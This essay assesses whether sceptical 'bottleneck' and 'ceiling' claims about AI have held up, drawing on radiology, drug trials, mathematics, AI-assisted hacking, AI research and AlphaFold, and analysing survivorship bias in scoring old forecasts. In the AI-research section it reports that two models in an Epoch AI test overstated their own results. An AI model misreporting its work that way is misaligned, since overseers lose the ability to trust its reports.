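In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to read medical scans better than radiologists could within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

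For at least one task, AI was good enough to help much sooner than these numbers suggest. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system sorted breast scans by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 29 per cent more cancers and cut reading work by 44 per cent.

But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa cited a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time on it and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. An AI that read every scan instantly would have freed about a third of their time, and hospitals could easily have filled that time by ordering more scans. The number of radiologists is therefore a poor measure of how slowly AI has spread, because it could rise even if every hospital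 used AI.

Unreliable AI also explains some of the delay. Mousa describes programs that did well on scans from the hospitals where they were trained and much worse on scans from elsewhere. If a program stays accurate when tested on scans from hospitals its makers have never dealt with, and those hospitals still refuse to use it, the obstacle is law, money or habit. Without that test, Hinton's failed advice is at least as strong evidence that people overestimated AI in 2016 as it is that hospitals are slow.

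Drug development is the best evidence for Kelly's view that experiments on living things take time. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, took less than 30 months to go from looking for a target in the body to testing a lung disease drug in people, which is fast for the industry. Those tests began in early 2022. The company published results from a trial of 71 patients more than three years later, in June 2025, and a drug normally needs larger trials after that.

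A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly 40 to 65 per cent of drugs in the past. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, much the same as usual. Only ten AI-discovered drugs had got that far, so the second figure could easily change. If it holds, AI has become better at designing molecules but not at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

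That is a failure of knowledge, which better AI might correct. The length of each trial is a delay that better AI cannot remove by itself, though people can shorten it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it 11 months later, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. So the evidence from drugs supports a middle claim, but the cap depends on how much governments want the result.

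### Mathematics and cyberattack

If outside obstacles cause most of the delay, AI should have effects soonest in fields with few of them, as it has in mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news reported that two organisations endorsed the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its announcement. By contrast, when Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998 about the densest way to stack spheres, a team of referees worked on it for years and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Refereeing was a bottleneck, and mathematicians got round it by writing proofs that a computer can check.

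Attackers on computer networks don't need permission either, and they can tolerate unreliable AI because a failed attempt usually does them little harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate had therefore risen roughly eightfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, though not all.

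The British agency added that the attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The defence was slow because a fix protects people only after thousands of organisations have installed it, while an attacker needs to find just one that has not. Slow institutions increase the danger in this case, which counts against the strong claim that delay keeps people safe.

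### Professionals who did not wait

Even in heavily regulated fields, people often start using AI before their employers have made any decision about it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of US government employees, 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week. These figures date from 2024 and 2025 and are self-reported, so they are rough.

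Programmers' use of AI can be measured better, because researchers can inspect the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions to public projects in the programming language Python. It estimated that, only about two years after ChatGPT's release, AI was writing 29 per cent of the Python functions, or small units of code, that US developers contributed.

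How fast AI seems to have spread depends on whether one counts users or hours. Second Thoughts, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports that 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of its mass-market launch. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent in three years, but a PC was much more expensive than a chatbot, so a family that bought one probably meant to use it a lot. People used AI for just 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If it makes those hours 25 per cent more productive, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

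This arithmetic helps explain why AI had changed the US economy so little by late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the money went on imports, which do not add to US output. These estimates cover only the effect of building AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large".

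Furman's estimate supports the weak claim, and it would support a middle claim if output stayed this flat while AI took on much more of people's work. It cannot show whether resistance or unreliability is responsible, because either would produce the same small number. Surveys could help by asking people who gave up on using AI for a task whether its answers were wrong or their employer told them to stop.

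### AI research

AI companies can use their own latest models immediately and face little regulation, so any remaining delay inside them probably comes from a bottleneck on building AI or from the limits of the AI itself.

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet METR estimated that the company's AI progress was only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right. If writing code used to take half of research time, making it 45 times faster would roughly double the overall pace, because somebody would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results.

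Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal measure of AI capability had risen steadily, and the company credited one unusually good model to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains,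 The News International reported.

The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement. But a steady rise could still occur if AI were speeding up research. If each advance takes more research than the last, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI's help may have been just enough to keep the pace steady. Checking this requires estimating how much research each advance takes, as well as how often advances come.

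In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI can supply the ideas by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are hard to interpret. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar weakness. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

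The delay in these tests came from the models' lack of good ideas and judgement, not from anything outside the AI. Such limits on AI have often been short-lived. A shortage of computing power would be a real bottleneck, because even a clever researcher would have to wait for computers. An AI company could find out which limit slows it more by giving some teams a better model and others more computing power, and comparing their progress.

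### Comparing the fields

The table shows which kind of bottleneck claim each result supports, if any.

| Field | What researchers or reporters found | Likelier cause of the delay | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming at one company | Ten months to double output | Practice, or waiting for better AI | Weak |
| Software releases | 145% more commits, 30% more releases | Human work at later stages, and perhaps poor quality | Middle, while people do that work |
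| Taxis on freeways | A ban in California after repeated errors | Defects in the AI | None |
| Taxis in New York and Massachusetts | No service despite a good record elsewhere | Political opposition | Weak |
| New drugs | Faster design, then years of trials | Trials, and poor knowledge of disease | Middle |
| Mathematics | Results checked within a day | Little delay | None |
| Cyberattack | A sharp rise within months | Little delay for attackers | None, and it counts against the strong claim |
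| AI research | 45 times the code, about twice the progress | Lack of ideas, and perhaps of computing power | Weak |

AI could be fast in mathematics and cyberattack because nobody delays it, or because it can quickly find out whether it has succeeded. A proof passes the checker or fails, and an attacker either gets in or does not. The two explanations make different predictions only where one condition holds without the other.

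Almost anyone can publish an app, but it is hard to know in advance whether people will want it. AI has led to many more apps without an increase in their use. Driverless taxis are close to the opposite case. Waymo can measure their safety on city streets, yet opponents have kept them out of New York. Resistance and the difficulty of checking whether a product works as hoped both seem to cause delay, and removing one is not enough. Bottleneck sceptics are right that real-world obstacles slow AI down, but not every slow result supports their view.

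### Why today's delays may not last

A delay caused by defects in AI should end once developers fix them. Waymo's trouble with construction zones, the failures on unfamiliar scans and the poor research ideas are all such defects, so they give no reason to expect that an AI without them would also spread slowly.

Human stages can disappear too. In the formula for software, unlimited code raises output by only 26 per cent because the formula holds the amount of human work fixed. If AI did enough of the checking to double what that stage can handle, the limit would rise to about two and a half times the original output. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved partly in this direction in less than a year.

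Politics could shorten or lengthen the delay. The AI Futures Project expects that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to influence officials and reduce bureaucracy. But the unions in Massachusetts opposed driverless taxis because the taxis might work well enough to replace their members. A more capable AI would threaten more people's jobs, so it might meet more resistance than today's AI.

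Delays that involve living bodies, such as clinical trials, are the most likely to last. Better AI could still reduce the number of failed trials, and an early sign of this would be a higher share of AI-discovered drugs passing phase II.

In software, researchers can watch for the change with data they already collect. Demirer and colleagues could repeat their measurement with each new generation of AI. If releases caught up with commits, the human bottleneck would be weakening. If commits rose tenfold and releases still rose by only 30 per cent, a middle bottleneck claim would have passed a hard test.

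## Which objections get remembered and counted

Some of the delays researchers have measured are real, but they don't fully explain why bottleneck claims have a better reputation than claims about AI's limits. That reputation also depends on which old objections could have been proven wrong by now and which ones people still quote.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, when he studied damage to American bombers. Inspectors could examine only the planes that returned, so the parts with the most holes were not necessarily the parts that most needed armour. Suppose enemy fire hits 100 planes in the engine and another 100 in the body. If 60 planes with engine damage crash and only 5 with body damage do, inspectors will see 40 damaged engines and 95 damaged bodies, and might armour the body although the engine needs it more. This mistake is called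 survivorship bias, and people also make it when they judge old objections by the ones that nobody has refuted.

### Equal truth and unequal survival

Suppose sceptics made 100 ceiling claims and 100 bottleneck claims, half of each were true, and each false ceiling claim had a 90 per cent chance of being disproved by now, compared with 10 per cent for each false bottleneck claim. On average, 45 of the 50 false ceiling claims would have been disproved, leaving 55 ceiling claims, of which 50 are true and 5 false. Only 5 of the 50 false bottleneck claims would have been disproved, leaving 95 bottleneck claims.

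Bottleneck claims now look far more reliable, although both kinds were true equally often. But a surviving ceiling claim has a 91 per cent chance of being true (50 out of 55), and a surviving bottleneck claim has a 53 per cent chance (50 out of 95). If t is the share of claims that were true and e is the exposure of the false ones, the chance that a survivor is true is

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − e)).

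Nobody knows the real values of t and e, so it helps to vary them.

| Kind of claim | Share true at the start | Exposure of false claims | Survivors out of 100 | Chance that a survivor is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 50% | 90% | 55 | 91% |
| Ceiling | 20% | 90% | 28 | 71% |
| Ceiling | 10% | 90% | 19 | 53% |
| Bottleneck | 0% | 10% | 90 | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 50% | 10% | 95 | 53% |
| Bottleneck | 80% | 10% | 98 | 82% |
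| Bottleneck | 50% | 50% | 75 | 67% |

With an exposure of 10 per cent, at least 90 of the 100 bottleneck claims survive even if all are false, so we can infer almost nothing from their survival rate about how many are true. A surviving bottleneck claim can still be very likely to be true, as in the row that starts at 80 per cent, but nearly all of that confidence has to come from people's original reasons for believing it.

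Survival is much stronger evidence for a ceiling claim than for most bottleneck claims. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1/(1 − e), which is 10 for the ceiling claims and about 1.1 for most of the bottleneck claims in the table. If one in ten ceiling claims was true at the start, a surviving ceiling claim is about as likely to be true as a surviving bottleneck claim from a group in which half were true at the start. So Brooks's claims about robot hands, which have lasted through years of heavy spending on robots, deserve more credit for lasting than Kelly's claim about curing ageing does.

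Memory can widen the gap. A failed claim that machines could never do something makes a good story, and people still repeat Dreyfus's remarks about chess. Suppose people remember 80 per cent of the failed ceiling claims but only 20 per cent of the failed bottleneck claims. They would then recall 36 failures among 91 ceiling claims, and one among 96 bottleneck claims. To correct for this, we have to look for bottleneck claims that now seem wrong.

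### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were answering Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI to bring about a "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning premise by premise:

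1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Detailed understanding will come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.
4. Copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, so the same brake applies.
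5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, is not speeding up exponentially, and faces a complexity brake of its own.
6. So human-level AI will not exist by 2045.

The conclusion is that AI is far away, with a date given, but the reason for it is a bottleneck on building AI. Later evidence has gone against the fifth premise. In January 2020 a leading language model could not reliably add one trophy to two, and less than seven years later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Something like a complexity brake may still slow later stages, since each advance might need more research than the last, but it did not keep AI research slow in the years after 2011.

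In an early reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people can build a thing without understanding it. Cannon had in mind scanning brains and simulating the scans, which has not produced human-level AI. But the general point was right, because developers trained today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain and still can't fully explain how the models work.

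AI Impacts made a different criticism, that Allen and Greaves said progress was slow and there was a long way to go without measuring either the speed or the distance. Without both measurements, nobody can work out whether getting there will take 20 years or 200.

The word "singularity" also makes their forecast hard to score. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. If Altman is right, the forecast failed 19 years early. But it has not failed if the test is human-level AI, since no machine can yet do everything that people can.

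### Deutsch and the missing philosophy

In an essay abridged on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, was sure that artificial general intelligence was possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming such a machine than Alan Turing would have been.

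Deutsch blamed bad philosophy. He follows Popper in thinking that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, not by extracting theories from experience. He thought nobody could begin to guess what a general intelligence has to do without this theory of knowledge, so he considered the whole problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology".

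Deutsch argued that philosophical progress is the bottleneck in building AI, not that AI is far away. He noted that humans can create explanations and apes can't, although their DNA differs very little, so the missing idea could be quite small. He thought it plausible that a single idea stood between people and the breakthrough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

Deutsch's essay also implies a ceiling for one type of AI. He wrote that treating an AGI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was as futile as treating infections by balancing the body's humours. Developers have since done something close to what he described, training language models on enormous amounts of text and then rewarding them for good answers. Those models now contribute ideas to mathematical research. His defenders can say that the models are still not generally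 intelligent, since by the essay's standard a program that lacks even one human cognitive ability is a failure, but it is hard to call the method futile.

Deutsch has since said what would persuade him. In September 2025, Altman asked him whether a future model that worked out quantum gravity, and could explain how, would count as AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes his answer: "I think it would, yes." According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, the model would also have to explain why it chose that problem. This matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing what to care about, and that nobody can test for that the way they would test software.

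To his credit, his answer makes the claim easier to refute. The Riemann proof doesn't meet the condition, because a mathematician guided the search. The test may also take longer than it seems. Physicists might need new experiments to find out whether a theory of quantum gravity was correct, so a machine could pass decades before anyone knew.

Both of these doubtful claims are about building AI. This fits the idea that exposure to testing matters, because new models test claims about building AI but not most claims about acting with it. So the bottleneck claims people still quote seem to be mainly about acting with AI. Two examples can't establish this, and there are exceptions among both kinds of claim. A shortage of computing power may really be slowing AI research, and Brooks's forecast that driverless taxis would not reach a large American city before 2032 has failed.

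### Did AlphaFold break a bottleneck?

Protein folding is harder to classify. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into affects what it does in the body. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years of painstaking work. After decades, scientists had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose sequences they knew.

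*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The team entered it in a 2020 competition to predict structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

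*AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that by 2022 a public database held AlphaFold's predictions for 214 million proteins. Finding that many structures by experiment, at three months each, would take more than 50 million years of work. This overstates the work AlphaFold saved, because some of the predictions are unreliable and nobody would have tried to find most of the structures by experiment. But a sceptic would have been wrong to say in 2010 that each new structure would always take months of laboratory work to learn.

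AlphaFold could do this only because other people had already done the slow work. Scientists found the first protein structures in the 1950s and began collecting them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, in the 1970s. AlphaFold learned from that archive, which by then held more than 170,000 structures, according to *Structural biology*. Some proteins appear in it several times. At three months per structure, the training data had taken more than 40,000 years of work.

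Kelly could therefore rightly cite AlphaFold as support for his view that discoveries need data and data come from experiments. His opponents could also rightly reply that 170,000 experiments made millions more unnecessary. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold improved considerably when it also trained on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured, so some of its training data needed no new experiments.

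The dispute is partly about what sceptics had said. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and says people raise this less often since AlphaFold. The critics' question implies a claim about AI's limits, which AlphaFold, a system far below superintelligence, has refuted for most natural proteins.

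*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* objects that AlphaFold did not solve the general problem. In standard mathematical models, folding is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Evolution has kept only a small and very regular set of proteins, and AlphaFold learned the patterns in that set. This explains AlphaFold's success well, but the critique goes too far when it says that any such system is guaranteed to fail on other proteins. Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention an artificial protein for which AlphaFold's prediction helped experimenters work out the real structure. An AI trying to do harm also wouldn't have to solve every case, since it could pick proteins whose structures it could predict.

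AlphaFold removed one slow step for many purposes and shortened others, but researchers still need experiments to check its predictions. One team tried it on 215 recent structures for which the usual shortcut, starting from the known shape of a similar protein, had probably failed. Its predictions were close enough to make the shortcut work in 208 cases. But the predictions typically differed from the published structures by 1.0 ångström, whereas two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.6. Biologists also used AlphaFold to suggest how a protein called midnolin grips its targets, and then altered the targets in the laboratory to check.

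We still don't know how much data a better system would have needed. Researchers could find out by training today's best methods only on structures published by 1990 and testing them on later ones. If the predictions were nearly as good as today's, that would mean most of the later experiments weren't needed to make them, and Kelly's bottleneck was much smaller than it seemed.

### Naming an objection by the part that lasted

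Allen and Greaves made several claims, so people can describe their objection as one about the date, the brain or scientific progress in general. If someone waits to see which claim holds up and then names the whole objection after it, the objection will nearly always seem to have held up. Suppose an objection makes three independent claims, each with an even chance of failing. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

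Bottleneck claims probably gain the most from this. If a sceptic said that AI was far away, would never understand language, and that society would adapt slowly, only the third claim still sounds sensible in 2026. A later reader may then remember that person as a bottleneck sceptic. The opposite also happens. For example, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put Littman's remark about slow social change among claims that AI is far off.

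Optimists relabel their forecasts too. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would fit into clothing and write images directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) notes that he would still call himself technically correct. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* describes a similar habit in the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted famines in the 1970s that did not happen. Ehrlich later took credit for foreseeing AIDS, although he had predicted disease caused by crowding and hunger.

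A forecaster's measured accuracy depends on who judges it. Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his own predictions to be right. The same article that criticises Ehrlich puts the true figure for those predictions at 7 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' volunteers, who judged statements from his 1999 book, rated 42 per cent of them correct. If judges can differ this much about one man's forecasts, a small difference between the records of two kinds of objection means very little.

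### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they would have seen it coming. It now seems obvious that playing chess well is different from being intelligent, but some early AI researchers believed that a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Muehlhauser tried to imagine judging the arguments of the time without knowing the outcome. He guessed that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive, but he could not be confident, or even sure he would have asked the right sceptical questions.

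Retelling also makes the losing side look more foolish than it was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". People still cite the quotation to mock the optimists. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had angrily denied saying it, and that another researcher accused the journalist of inventing quotations. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Minsky was still too optimistic, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". But judging the sceptics of 1970 against a forecast of three to eight years, rather than a generation, gives them too much credit.

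Hindsight probably makes bottleneck claims look better in 2026. People now know that AI became very capable and that the economy changed little, so "capabilities will race ahead while society lags" sounds like common sense. Few people said this in 2010. A sceptic should get credit for it only if they predicted both the rapid progress in AI and the slow change in society, as Kelly nearly did in 2008.

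### The year of judging

The same objections look different depending on when somebody scores them.

| Objection | Judged in 1990 | Judged in 2015 | Judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital computers will not translate languages well (Dreyfus, 1965) | Standing | Weaker | Refuted |
| Human-level AI is more than 50 years away (42% of computer scientists in a 1972 survey) | Open | Open | Confirmed |
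| No program that only plays chess will beat everyone (Hofstadter, 1979) | Standing | Refuted | Refuted |
| Running a program is not enough for understanding (Searle, 1980) | Untestable | Untestable | Untestable |
| Smarter-than-human AI will not bring instant discoveries (Kelly, 2008) | Not yet made | Untested | Untested |
| A complexity brake will prevent human-level AI by 2045 (Allen and Greaves, 2011) | Not yet made | Open | Date open, reason doubtful |
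| AGI must wait for a better theory of knowledge (Deutsch, 2012) | Not yet made | Open | Doubtful |
| Evil AI is hundreds of years away (Ng, 2015) | Not yet made | Open | Less credible |

Of the three claims about AI's limits in the table that events could refute, two had failed by 2026. The exception is the 1972 view, which was about a date. In 1990, however, the claims about AI's limits would have seemed to have aged well. They had outlasted the optimists' forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, and people could naturally have concluded that they had lasted because they were true.

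The bottleneck claims in the table are also much younger. Dreyfus's claim is 61 years old and Kelly's is 18, while Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay only last year. Even if a younger claim is equally easy to test, there has been less time to prove it wrong. If very capable AI arrives and the share of false bottleneck claims that have been exposed rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the 95 survivors in the earlier example will drop to 55. Bottleneck claims would then have the same record as ceiling claims, although no more of them would be false than before.

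Whether an objection looks wrong depends as much on its wording as on the year in which it is judged. In 1966 an advisory committee to the US government found that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". That was a reasonable claim about the next few years, and later progress doesn't change that. But the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. If people took the committee to mean that machines would never translate well, that stronger claim looked sound in 1990 but looks wrong now.

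### How to count fairly

A fair count would start with a fixed list of sources, such as every article about the future of AI in a few magazines between 1960 and 2015. Researchers would have to include claims that nobody remembers. They would split mixed objections into parts and classify each part before anyone looked up what happened to it. Two people would classify every claim separately, so readers could see how often they disagree.

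Researchers in 2026 already know that computers beat people at chess, so they can't judge old claims completely blind to how they turned out. They could reduce the problem by writing the rules first, removing names and dates, and having one group classify the claims and another score them.

Most importantly, they should report untested claims separately. Suppose that, of the 200 claims in the earlier example, 90 per cent of the ceiling claims and 10 per cent of the bottleneck claims have been tested, and that true and false claims of each type were equally likely to be tested.

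| Kind of claim | Failed a test | Passed a test | Not yet tested | Share not refuted | Share of tested claims that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ceiling claims | 45 | 45 | 10 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 bottleneck claims | 5 | 5 | 90 | 95% | 50% |

Bottleneck claims look much better when judged by the share that nobody has refuted, but the last column correctly shows that the two kinds of claim were true equally often. That column is accurate only if true claims are no more likely to be tested than false ones. Its figure for bottleneck claims is also very uncertain, because 5 passes out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

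Existing studies meet only some of these conditions. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collected many sceptical remarks, which would help start a list of sources. But they sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". This assumes the objections are mistaken before any scoring begins and leaves no category for a true one. AI Impacts treated Allen and Greaves more neutrally, separating their premises and calling the controversial ones open questions, but it covered only one article.

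Muehlhauser found the problem with Minsky's quotation by checking the original texts. He worked from histories of the field rather than a fixed list, and he mostly studied optimists. He also wanted to know whether other people who read similar sources would form the same impressions, which is a good reason to have a second judge. Armstrong and colleagues' database of 257 predictions is closer to a fixed list, but it is mainly useful for forecasts with dates. Brooks stated his forecasts and their dates in advance, but he scores them himself.

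The 2026 article *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* scores the claims of one technology writer, whom it describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic its author had seen. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". The article finds him wrong about nearly everything, but it excludes unfalsifiable and unresolved claims without saying how many there were. The result also depends largely on who is chosen to represent sceptics, since Narayanan and Kapoor would score much better.

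New claims would be easier to count fairly than old ones. Researchers could collect what sceptics and their opponents published in 2026, classify it now, and state what would refute each claim and by when. Marcus and Brundage have already done most of this for their bet on ten tasks, but those tasks test what AI can do. A similar list for bottleneck claims would also need to include predicted delays, such as how many years a new drug will take once AI can plan the trials.
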